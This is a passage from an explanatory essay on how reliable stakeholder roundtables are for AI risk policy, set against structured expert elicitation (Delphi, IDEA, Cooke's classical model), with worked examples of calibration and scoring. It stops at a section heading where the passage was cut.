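# How reliable are stakeholder roundtables as inputs to AI risk policy?

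## Roundtables, elicitation and what reliability means

Public bodies often have to make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) with little data on the risks, so many of them hold stakeholder roundtables, in which invited parties discuss an issue freely and the organiser writes a summary afterwards. The main alternative is structured elicitation, in which an analyst asks experts fixed questions, collects their answers privately and combines them by a rule stated in advance. Structured elicitation is still uncommon in AI policy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the Delphi method, a series of anonymous questionnaires, among techniques that AI risk assessors had not yet widely adopted.

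The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society accumulates slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Environmental health policy can face the same dilemma. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* presents formal elicitation as one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive science.

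*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Benchmark tests fill little of this gap, because they show whether a system can do something, not how often anyone will use it to cause harm. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call on developers to assess large-scale risks but leave most of the method undefined. Human judgement is used to fill these gaps. Jackson and colleagues see this partly as compensation for weak testing, and warn that heavy reliance on it shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective opinion.

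### How a roundtable runs

A ministry or institute convening a roundtable picks perhaps twenty or thirty people, usually to cover the sectors, with some from AI companies, universities and campaign groups, and a few officials. Standing counts for a lot in this choice, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a review for conservation decision makers, Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) report that years of experience, age and peer recommendation typically show no correlation with how well experts judge under uncertainty.

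The organiser then sets the agenda and may send out reading. Before one AI policy dialogue on July 23, 2026, participants received a background guide from Brookings, now online as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a title that already states a conclusion. Such a guide saves time and gives everyone a common set of facts. But because the participants have all just read the same account, their agreement afterwards is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had not read it.

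Roundtables are often held under the Chatham House Rule, which says that participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. The rule is meant to encourage candour, since an official can voice doubts about a ministry's policy without seeing them attributed in a newspaper. But it doesn't hide speakers from each other, so a junior researcher who thinks a famous professor is wrong still has to say so in front of the professor. It also prevents outside readers from taking a speaker's interests into account. A remark that current safeguards are adequate, for example, deserves less weight if it came from a company that sells them.

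Finally, the organiser's staff write the summary, choosing which remarks to keep and how to report disagreement. They seldom give counts. Jackson and colleagues write of "broad agreement" on one point and of concerns among "some workshop participants" on another, and a reader cannot tell whether "some" means two of the 22 or ten. That does little harm in their case, since they set out only to list open questions. Other meetings end in a declaration. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others helped draw up a set of principles after the king's summit.

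A structured elicitation could involve the same people as a roundtable. The analyst defines each question by an event, a threshold and a date, so that people can later agree on the answer. Each expert privately gives a probability or a range before hearing the others' answers. Some protocols then show the experts one another's answers, or let them debate, and collect a second private answer. A formula chosen beforehand, sometimes a plain average, combines the answers into a single judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated the probability of different severities of harm from each risk over five years, under two scenarios. One scenario assumed that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025)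 recommends formal protocols of this sort, training in probability estimates, and panels mixed enough for individual biases to average out.

### Estimates, values and practical knowledge

A body that consults people may want estimates of fact, value judgements or practical knowledge. Estimates of fact concern how likely something is and how large it would be, such as the probability that attackers use an AI system to shut down a hospital network before the end of 2028. Value judgements concern what is acceptable, such as how much of that risk a country should bear in return for cheaper diagnosis. Practical knowledge concerns what would work, such as whether a hospital's night staff could report an incident within the deadline in a draft rule.

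The risk researcher Mark Burgman urges policymakers to decide whether they want estimates of fact, predictions, or advice on the best course of action from experts. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, an account of an article he wrote with the conservation scientist William Sutherland, he argues that advice assumes the expert shares the decision maker's values and objectives, so experts should supply and assess evidence and leave the decision to others. But policy also depends on public opinion, budgets and existing institutions, and an expert who knows all these well may have sensible recommendations. That is a reason to let experts give advice, but a much weaker reason not to record which of their statements are estimates and which are preferences.

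Wintle and colleagues give a case where the difference between estimates and decisions mattered. In 1936 an expert, Froggatt, clearly predicted that the cane toad would be invasive, but political and public pressure pushed its release through anyway. The toad spread as a pest, and people remember this as a failure of expert foresight. An inquiry that didn't separate the good estimate from the bad decision would have drawn the wrong lesson about experts.

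What "reliable" means depends on the kind of input. An estimate of fact is reliable if it proves correct or, for probabilities, if the events happen about as often as the estimates imply. Events can't confirm a value judgement, so its reliability depends on whether the people consulted represent those who will live with the decision, and whether another equally legitimate group would have reached much the same view. Expertise in machine learning gives no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. Practical knowledge is reliable if the person offering it has done the job and the proposal works when someone tries it. On practical matters, one person can be right when everyone else in the room is wrong, so averaging a night nurse's warning with thirty other opinions would lose the most valuable contribution to the consultation.

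The case for replacing meetings with elicitation mainly concerns estimates of fact, and roundtables have strengths elsewhere. Wintle and colleagues cite the planning of a Canadian hydroelectric facility, where local residents and Indigenous communities added their knowledge to that of technical experts. This gave a broader understanding of the effects of changes in the river's flow and made the analysis more acceptable to stakeholders.

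Free discussion tends to run together a risk's probability, its size and how much of it is tolerable. The sentence "AI-generated disinformation poses an unacceptable risk to elections" implies all three without stating any of them. Someone who thinks the harm nearly certain but modest can sign it, and so can someone who thinks it improbable but ruinous. Wintle and colleagues warn that vague language lets experts inflate a risk to be on the safe side, or play it down to avoid obstacles to development. Jackson and colleagues find the same vagueness in companies' safety frameworks, where a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" to a weapon maker identifies a real concern but gives no enforceable figure. California's SB 53 partly separates the three by tying catastrophic risk to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Legislators made the value judgement when they chose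 those numbers, which leaves experts to estimate how likely a given system is to contribute to such an event.

### Calibration and the Brier score

For estimates of fact, a consultation method should pass three tests: calibration, resistance to dominance and capture, and stability under reframing. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a panel gives each of ten events an 80% chance, about eight should happen. If only six do, the panel looks overconfident by 20 percentage points.

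A short record is weak evidence of poor calibration. If a panel gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, and those probabilities are right, six or fewer will still happen about 12% of the time. If the panel made a hundred such forecasts and only sixty of the events happened, luck would no longer be a serious explanation. Judging a panel's calibration therefore requires many questions whose answers become known, which is hard in AI risk, where the most important questions may never be settled.

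The usual way to put a number on forecasting accuracy comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed to take the gap between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts. In the version now common for yes-or-no events, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is as bad as possible. (Brier's own version adds up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2.) For the panel above:

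- Each of the six events that happened contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which makes 0.24.
- Each of the four that did not contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which makes 2.56.
- The total is 2.80, and the average over ten forecasts is 0.28.

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The panel did worse because squaring penalizes confident misses heavily. If it had said 60% every time, it would have scored 0.24, the best possible score for a constant forecast. Brier wanted a score with this property. Older scoring schemes tempted forecasters to write down something other than what they believed, whereas under his, a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

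Forecasts need to tell cases apart as well as be calibrated. Brier worked through ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale. The actual forecasts did better, with a lower score of 0.19, because they gave higher chances of rain on the occasions when it rained.

Something similar applies when experts give ranges instead of probabilities. An expert asked how many people a certain kind of AI-enabled fraud will affect next year can always be safe by answering "between zero and eight billion". A narrower range is more informative, and so more useful, but it makes good calibration harder. Most people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. According to Wintle and colleagues, ranges that people say they are 90% sure of typically contain the true answer half the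 time or less.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. They face a fairly predictable task and find out within a day or so whether they were right. Wintle and colleagues note that risk assessors do not usually develop their judgement through practice with this kind of feedback. AI experts have had no comparable feedback to correct their confidence about events five years away.

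### Dominance, capture and framing

Dominance occurs when one or a few participants sway a group's judgement through status, confidence or talking time instead of evidence. Influence is appropriate when the group moves towards a member who knows more. To distinguish the two, an organiser needs each person's private estimate from before the discussion and some indication of who had the better evidence. Roundtables normally collect neither, so a reported consensus could reflect thirty independent opinions or one person's forceful opinion.

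Capture happens when an interested party steers a result through who is invited, what is asked or who writes the summary. It does not require bad faith. The Cambridge account lists a stake in the decision among the influences on expert judgement, and adds that experts often vastly overestimate their own objectivity. When AI companies help write principles for AI, as Constantin describes, they have an opening to shape rules for themselves. They also know things about their systems that nobody else knows, which is a good reason to include them. Structured elicitation protects against only some forms of capture. Fixing the rule for combining judgements beforehand removes the summary writer's discretion, but an organiser can still recruit sympathetic experts or leave out an awkward question.

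A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or scaled when its content stays the same. Wintle and colleagues report that experts judge the same action differently when asked about mortality than when asked about survival, although each figure determines the other. An organiser can check for framing effects by splitting a panel at random, then asking one half for the chance that a safeguard fails within a year and the other half for the chance that it holds. If the first half says 10%, the second should say about 90%. If the second half says 75%, the wording has moved the estimate by 15 points, provided the halves are large enough to rule out chance differences between them. Ambiguity is a separate problem. Sutherland gives the example of asking how many diseased animals there are in an area, which some experts will take to include animals that have recovered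 and others will not. Careful definition fixes ambiguity, but framing effects can remain.

### Summaries without probabilities

A roundtable summary that contains no probabilities cannot be given a Brier score. "Participants expressed concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks" is compatible with any outcome. Even "very unlikely" is too vague to score. Wintle and colleagues ask whether the phrase means 10% or 30%, and the choice affects the result. If the event happens, the 10% reading scores 0.81 and the 30% reading 0.49; if it does not, they score 0.01 and 0.09. Unless a number is recorded beforehand, anyone can choose the reading that suits them once the outcome is known.

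Burgman thinks only testing can separate good experts from poor ones, and a body that gathers only statements that can't be scored never tests its experts. It can hold a roundtable every year for a decade without learning whose warnings came true or whether the discussion improved anyone's judgement. It also can't tell whether this year's "serious concern" is greater than last year's.

Expressing a judgment as a number does not always make it checkable. If an elicitation puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% over ten years, it could take ten years to learn the single outcome, which will reveal little about whether 2% was right. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a risk model is valid until outcomes have tested it, and the point of the model is to avoid those outcomes. An analyst can instead score the same experts on seed questions, which are questions from their field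 whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. It is uncertain how well those scores predict accuracy on the catastrophe question, since Wintle and colleagues caution that an expert who does well in one domain may do badly in a closely related one.

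## How structured elicitation protocols work

Open discussion has well-known faults. Confident people talk most, juniors defer to seniors, key words stay vague, and whoever writes the summary decides what the group thought. Structured elicitation protocols add steps to deal with faults like these. Four protocols cover most of the range, from the nominal group technique, which is a meeting with a few extra rules, to Roger Cooke's classical model, in which the experts need never discuss their answers with each other.

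### The nominal group technique

According to *Ideometrics*, a review of methods for generating and ranking ideas, the American management scholars Andre Delbecq, Andrew Van de Ven and David Gustafson introduced the nominal group technique in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They wanted to keep the benefits of meeting in person without letting forceful speakers take over. The group is "nominal" because its members do much of the work alone, though in the same room.

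McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe four stages of the nominal group technique. In the first, the facilitator puts a question to the group and gives everyone up to twenty minutes to write down ideas in silence. Everyone then has a list before hearing anyone else's, whereas in an open meeting the first speaker tends to set the subject. In the second, the facilitator goes round the table, taking one idea from each person and writing it on a flipchart word for word, until nobody has anything to add. There is no debate at this stage, so talking time doesn't depend on confidence and nobody can talk an idea down before it reaches the chart. *MycoKey Round Table Discussions of Future Directions in Research* describes a scientific meeting on mycotoxins (poisons that moulds produce in food) where the organisers had the moderator speak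 last, which makes it harder for the person running the session to set the tone.

Next, the group discusses what each entry means, to clear up vague wording, and merges duplicates if everyone agrees. Finally, each person privately ranks their top five ideas, giving five points to the most important, four to the next and so on, and the facilitator adds up the points. A junior researcher can leave a professor's idea off their list without anyone knowing, and the ranking comes from the point totals rather than someone's recollection of the discussion.

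Totals can still mislead because they don't distinguish strong but divided support from broad, mild support. With seven voters, an idea that three people rank first and four leave out gets 15 points, the same as an idea that five people rank third. The organiser should therefore publish the spread of votes as well.

Private voting doesn't make the discussion anonymous. McMillan and colleagues warn that people with less power may not feel able to contradict someone more powerful. They note that organisers usually group people of similar status, for instance by separating patients from pharmacists. After running separate groups, one research team had participants rank the combined results individually, discuss them in mixed groups and rank them again. The recommended maximum is seven people to a group, so a roundtable of thirty would need at least five groups.

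The technique usually produces a ranked list, which suits a body deciding which risks to examine but doesn't show how likely each risk is. Forecasters have adapted the technique to estimate likelihoods. In the version described in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, each person makes a forecast alone and explains it to the group, and the moderator later combines the forecasts, usually as a weighted average.

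### Delphi

The Delphi method collects expert judgments without a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed it in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a traditional group meeting would give. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* defines it by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical average at the end.

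Panellists answer a questionnaire privately over two or more rounds and never learn who gave which answer, so a panellist's status can't add weight to their argument. Between rounds, the facilitator sends everyone a summary of the whole panel's answers, including those of quieter members. Panellists can then change their minds without embarrassment. The mean or median of the last round becomes the group's judgement, so nobody has to negotiate wording.

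In the classical version, the first round is open. Panellists name the issues that matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. In later rounds, panellists give numerical answers, and the facilitator reports the median and the quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. Panellists whose answers fall outside that range may have to give reasons. Most studies use a simpler version that starts with a ready-made questionnaire, runs for two or three rounds and often doesn't ask for reasons. Skipping the open round saves time, but the organiser then chooses the questions, which gives an interested party an opportunity to capture the process.

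Rowe and Wright compared panels that received no feedback, only averages, or other members' reasons. Accuracy improved most in the panels that received reasons. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. A panellist who sees only an average learns only that most people disagree, which can bring back the pressure to conform that Delphi was meant to remove. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend sending the average together with every panellist's reasons. If the facilitator sends only a selection of comments, as in the health studies that McMillan and colleagues describe, the facilitator still has some of the discretion that a summary writer has.

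Polling should stop when answers stop changing, even if they still differ. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to run more rounds to force agreement when panellists have good grounds for different forecasts. People also drop out in each round. In one pharmacy study that McMillan and colleagues list, 109 people agreed to take part and 47 finished. If dissenters are the most likely to leave, the panel will seem to converge even though nobody has changed their mind.

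Health researchers often use Delphi to decide whether a panel agrees on a statement. Under one common rule, panellists rate the statement from 1 to 9, and it passes if the median is at least 7. The panel is considered to disagree if at least a third rate the statement at the opposite end of the scale from their peers. Researchers must set such rules before the first round, because otherwise they could choose a threshold that gives the result they prefer.

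### The IDEA protocol

*Nominal Versus Delphi Techniques* reports that advocates of nominal groups regard face-to-face contact as the method's main advantage, while advocates of Delphi regard it as the main disadvantage of nominal groups. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) allows discussion, but only between two private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, reports that the protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions.

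Suppose a health ministry asks how many hospitals in its country will report a cyberattack that interrupts patient care next year. Each expert answers four questions in order:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about what could push the number down or up. If the best guess came first, they would tend to anchor on it and set their limits too close. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as zero and every hospital in the country. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would imply that the expert thinks the truth is more likely to be outside the range than inside it.

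An expert might give a lowest value of 10, a highest of 50 and a best guess of 20, with 60% confidence that the range contains the true value. To compare experts, the analyst rescales every range to the same confidence level, often 80%, by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by the ratio of the two levels. The lower limit here becomes 20 − 10 × 80/60 = 6.7 and the upper limit becomes 20 + 30 × 80/60 = 60. Hemming and colleagues cite an earlier finding that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level and the analyst rescales afterwards than when they are asked for a fixed level. The rescaling is approximate, and experts can correct the result in the second round. For the probability of a single event, experts answer only three questions (lowest, highest and best guess), because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

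During the first round, experts may consult anyone except each other. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background information until experts have given their first estimates, since they may anchor on any figures in it. Brookings, by contrast, sent out a briefing before its policy dialogue.

The analyst then shows the panel a graph of everyone's estimates under code names. The facilitator picks out estimates that differ sharply and asks what could make the true value high or low. Panelists use this discussion to share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, but they don't try to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the lowest figures, the highest figures and the best guesses separately.

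Hemming and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral predator, on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round the average best guess was 10.16, although every expert but one had said 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The example shows that discussion can catch an extreme answer, and that a single extreme answer can distort an average. The median would have been 0.50 or less even in the first round.

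Averaging experts' ranges can also produce a range that none of them believes. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 10, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 90 and 100. Averaging their limits gives a range of 45 to 55, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both possibilities open. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* cites an analysis in which averaged ranges passed a basic test of calibration in only 18 of 33 studies. The guide to IDEA acknowledges such results but keeps the simple average for now because participants understand it easily and it needs no assumptions about the shape of each expert's uncertainty.

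Hemming and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 participants and no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and collecting the answers takes another two to six weeks. IDEA can also help a group rank issues. For the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. The organisers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure wouldn't distort them.

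### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and the basic version of IDEA weight every expert equally, so a poor estimator who doesn't improve after discussion counts as much as the best member of the panel. Cooke's classical model addresses this by testing each expert on seed questions, usually ten or more, in addition to the questions the client cares about. Experts normally don't see each other's answers or take part in a second round, which removes both dominance and the pressure to conform.

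For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks there is only a 5% chance that the true value is below the 5th percentile. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the shares of true values that fall in these intervals over many questions, from lowest to highest, should be p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

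Once the analyst knows the true answers to the N seed questions, a count gives the observed shares s₁ to s₄. The distance between observed and expected shares is the relative information:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an interval with no true values in it contributes zero. I(s, p) is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as the expert's, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this badly calibrated through bad luck.

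Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, who is overconfident, the four intervals contain 3, 3, 2 and 2 of the true values. For the second, who is cautious, they contain 0, 5, 5 and 0.

| Interval | Expected share | Overconfident expert: share | Contribution | Cautious expert: share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5375 | 0 | 0 |
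| 5th to 50th | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.1216 | 0.5 | 0.0527 |
| 50th to 95th | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.1622 | 0.5 | 0.0527 |
| Above 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2773 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative information | | | 0.5310 | | 0.1054 |
| Times 2N = 20 | | | 10.62 | | 2.11 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.014 | | 0.55 |

The overconfident expert's 90% ranges missed the truth on five of ten questions. That is about the miss rate Wintle and colleagues report as typical, but it gives a score of only 0.014. The cautious expert's ranges never missed. A perfectly calibrated expert would have no misses in ten questions about 35% of the time, so the cautious expert's result is only weak evidence that the ranges are too wide.

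The calibration score also detects errors that a simple count of hits would miss. Hemming gives the example of an expert whose 90% ranges contain nine of ten true values, as expected, while the tenth falls below its range. All ten values are below the expert's medians, which means the expert consistently guesses too high, and the calibration score is 0.003.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says ten seed questions can identify only gross differences between experts, and defends the number as a compromise because panels usually contain such differences. A common rule for this kind of test requires at least five expected results in every interval, which would take 100 seed questions. With ten, the best possible score is 0.83, for true values that fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the intervals, because the expected count of 0.5 in each outer interval can't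 be matched exactly. More questions distinguish experts more sharply. If both experts kept the same shares over twenty questions, the overconfident expert's score would drop to about 0.0001. The cautious expert's would fall to about 0.24, because never missing in twenty questions is stronger evidence that the ranges are too wide.

Cooke's classical model weights experts by scoring each expert's answers as a set, rather than by averaging scores for single questions, such as the Brier score. An expert who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same average Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The classical model would give the expert a lower score if all 100 tosses landed heads.

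### From scores to weights

Calibration alone would favour experts who give very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over that range. It uses the relative information formula again, with the expert's probabilities (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) in place of s and the share of the range that each interval covers in place of p.

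Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who gives percentiles of 20, 40 and 60 divides the range into shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and scores 0.56. An expert who gives 30, 40 and 50 has an interval half as wide and scores 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the even spread is on a logarithmic scale. Information scores depend on what the other experts said, so they are not comparable between studies.

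An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose the overconfident expert's information score is 1.15 and the cautious expert's is 0.56. Their products are 0.014 × 1.15 = 0.016 and 0.55 × 0.56 = 0.31, so the overconfident expert gets about 5% of the total weight and the cautious expert about 95%. With a cut-off of 0.05, the cautious expert would get all the weight.

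The combined judgement is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If the overconfident expert puts the chance that losses will pass some threshold at 2% and the cautious expert puts it at 20%, equal weights give 11%. Performance weights give about 19%, or 20% with the cut-off at 0.05.

Narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration. Cooke notes that information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The overconfident expert would need an information score about 39 times as high to get the same weight as the cautious one. Information scores mainly affect the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

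The cut-off ensures that experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where to set it, so an analyst can use a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it so low that everyone gets some weight, or try every level and keep the one that gives the combined judgement the best score on the seed questions. Cooke says that this last option usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

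In a study of what Asian carp, an invasive fish, might do to Lake Erie, eleven experts answered seed questions on topics such as the biomass of walleye in the lake and the share of fish in the diet of white bass. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists their calibration scores, which ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76. The best cut-off gave all the weight to the expert who scored 0.76, whose product of calibration and information was 0.65. Another expert had a higher product, 0.68, but got no weight because the cut-off applies only to calibration, and that expert's calibration score was 0.53.

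Weighting the experts equally gave a combined judgement with a respectable calibration score of 0.31 but an information score of 0.29, lower than any individual expert's. The information score was low because combining the judgements of people who disagree produces wide ranges. The single expert did better on both measures, but the comparison favours that expert because the analysts used the same 15 questions to choose the expert and to score the result. A fair test needs questions that the analysts did not use to set the weights.

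A government would find it awkward to explain that it had consulted eleven experts but used only one expert's numbers. Cooke answers that the others aren't rejected, since a smaller group already captures their input and the study still reports their reasoning. A body that finds this unconvincing can use a fixed cut-off, such as 0.05, which would have kept nine of the eleven carp experts. It should choose the cut-off before seeing the results, because an analyst who tries several before picking one can steer the answer.

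### Agreement by discussion or by formula

A group can also produce a single estimate by agreeing on one. The best-known structured protocol that works this way is SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework. Experts first write down private estimates, and then a facilitator helps them agree on one probability distribution. In more recent descriptions of SHELF, the group falls back on an average if the experts can't agree. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) compare SHELF with IDEA and the classical model in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, and know of no adequately large experiment that has tested the three against each other.

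The main argument for seeking agreement is that one expert may know something decisive. Suppose nine experts put the chance of an incident at 10%, and a tenth, who has read unpublished incident reports, puts it at 70%. The plain average is 16%. In a discussion, the tenth expert can describe the reports and the others can judge how much they matter, which seems a better use of the evidence than giving it a tenth of the weight. But the nine might pressure the tenth into giving way. If the group reports only an agreed figure of 15%, an outsider can't tell whether the nine examined the reports and found them unimportant or just outnumbered someone who was right. IDEA's second private estimate helps because it records who changed their estimate and by how much.

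When a formula combines the estimates, anyone who has the individual answers can repeat the calculation, change the weights and see how much the result depends on them. A single average can still hide a deep division. If five experts say 1% and five say 60%, the average is 30.5%, which none of them believes. Hanea and colleagues mention an argument for giving the decision maker separate estimates, rather than a combined one, when experts belong to schools of thought that far apart. The guide to IDEA recommends publishing every expert's final estimate next to the average, which would reveal such a split with little extra work.

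Discussion also makes experts' errors more alike, so their agreement afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks. The classical model avoids this by keeping the answers separate, but then an expert who has misread a question may never find out. Hanea and colleagues count catching such misreadings among the main benefits of discussion, along with the reasons experts give each other, which decision makers need as much as the numbers.

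They consider only estimates of fact, and for these they dismiss all informal methods as "simply unscientific". The criticism is largely fair for an ordinary roundtable, which seeks agreement through discussion without first collecting private estimates.

### What no protocol supplies

Elicitation protocols don't determine which questions an organiser should ask. Hanea and colleagues assume that, before any elicitation, the client has defined the decision, set out its objectives and identified the unknown quantities that matter to it. If a ministry asks ten experts how likely an AI model is to leak patient records, it may get a careful answer and still overlook a bigger danger, such as staff trusting the model's wrong diagnoses. Delphi's open first round gives panellists some chance to raise such omissions. In IDEA and the classical model, the team that writes the questions is mostly responsible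 for catching them. The IDEA guide suggests that at least two specialists from outside the panel review the draft questions.

Seed questions are even harder to write. Hanea and colleagues want them to resemble the real questions as closely as possible, both in format and in the kind of thinking they require. The specialists who help write them can't sit on the panel, which is a loss in a small field. The best source is data that will appear soon after the elicitation, but the analyst often has to use recent results from the same or a neighbouring field. If the seed questions test the wrong skill, the formula will look objective but give the most weight to the wrong people.

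Choosing experts is no easier. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, separate three things an expert needs: knowledge of the subject, the ability to apply it to new circumstances, and the ability to express it in numbers and probabilities. A distinguished career mainly shows knowledge. For their study of the Great Barrier Reef, they invited 305 people and asked those who joined to name three experts and three people who wouldn't normally count as experts but might have some insight. In the end, 76 people took part, in eight randomly formed groups.

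Hanea and colleagues report that panels of 5 to 12 people are enough for a fairly stable average. Below five, one odd answer can swing the result, and above twelve, each extra person adds little. But averaging cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low. If everyone on a panel learned the subject at the same three companies, they may share a blind spot. Equal weights and a second round of estimates won't remove it, and seed questions would expose it only if they happened to cover it.

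## Experiments that compare meetings with structured groups

Designers of structured protocols expect them to produce more accurate judgements than ordinary meetings. Experimenters can test this by giving groups questions with known answers, having some meet normally and others follow a protocol, and comparing their errors. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the early experiments on Delphi, one such protocol. Delphi groups did better than ordinary interacting groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. The review also compares them with statistical groups, in which an analyst averages the estimates of people who never interact. Delphi groups did better than these in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two.

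### What the tallies count

Each study counts once in these tallies, regardless of its size or margin. Rowe and Wright left one study out of the tally comparing Delphi with ordinary groups because its results were mixed. In that study, Delphi was more accurate on almanac questions, which ask for facts anyone could look up, and less accurate on forecasts. This is a concern for policy bodies, which mostly want forecasts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

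The five-to-one score in Delphi's favor is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the two methods were equally good, so that each of the six decisive studies was a coin toss, Delphi would win at least five about 11% of the time. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical estimates, which left a score of three to one. Delphi would do at least that well by chance 31% of the time.

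Twelve to two is much harder to attribute to chance, since coin tosses would produce at least twelve wins in fourteen less than 1% of the time. But Rowe and Wright counted some weak wins. Five of the twelve studies reported significant gains in accuracy from one Delphi round to the next, and two of those may describe the same data. In another five, Delphi was ahead more often than not, or by a margin that could have been chance. The other two found gains only under some conditions. In one, staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them.

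Part of the gain may come from answering twice. In two studies, control groups that answered again without seeing anyone else's estimates did at least as well as the Delphi groups.

Rowe and Wright favour another explanation for the gains, which is that the best-informed panellists keep their answers while the others move towards the average. Suppose the true answer is 20. Three well-informed panellists say 18, 20 and 22, and three poorly informed ones say 40, 50 and 60, so the average is 35. If the poorly informed panellists each move halfway to the average and the others don't move, the new average is about 31, which is closer to the truth. Rowe and Wright found this pattern in their own experiment, where the panellists who were most accurate in the first round changed their answers least. If the panellists who kept their answers were stubborn instead of well informed, further rounds could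 make the average worse.

Rowe and Wright's main warning is that laboratory Delphi differs from the real procedure. Experimenters usually recruit students, ask them things like the diameter of Jupiter, and send back a mean or median without anyone's reasons. Rowe and Wright argue that such a weak version is a poor test of the method, so a properly run Delphi might beat meetings by more than the tallies suggest. But the experiments simplified meetings too. In a real meeting, members know the subject, care about the result and have some idea whose opinion to trust. Rowe and Wright concede that this could make a traditional group more valuable than Delphi, though they call the idea conjecture and still recommend Delphi.

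### Graefe and Armstrong's experiment

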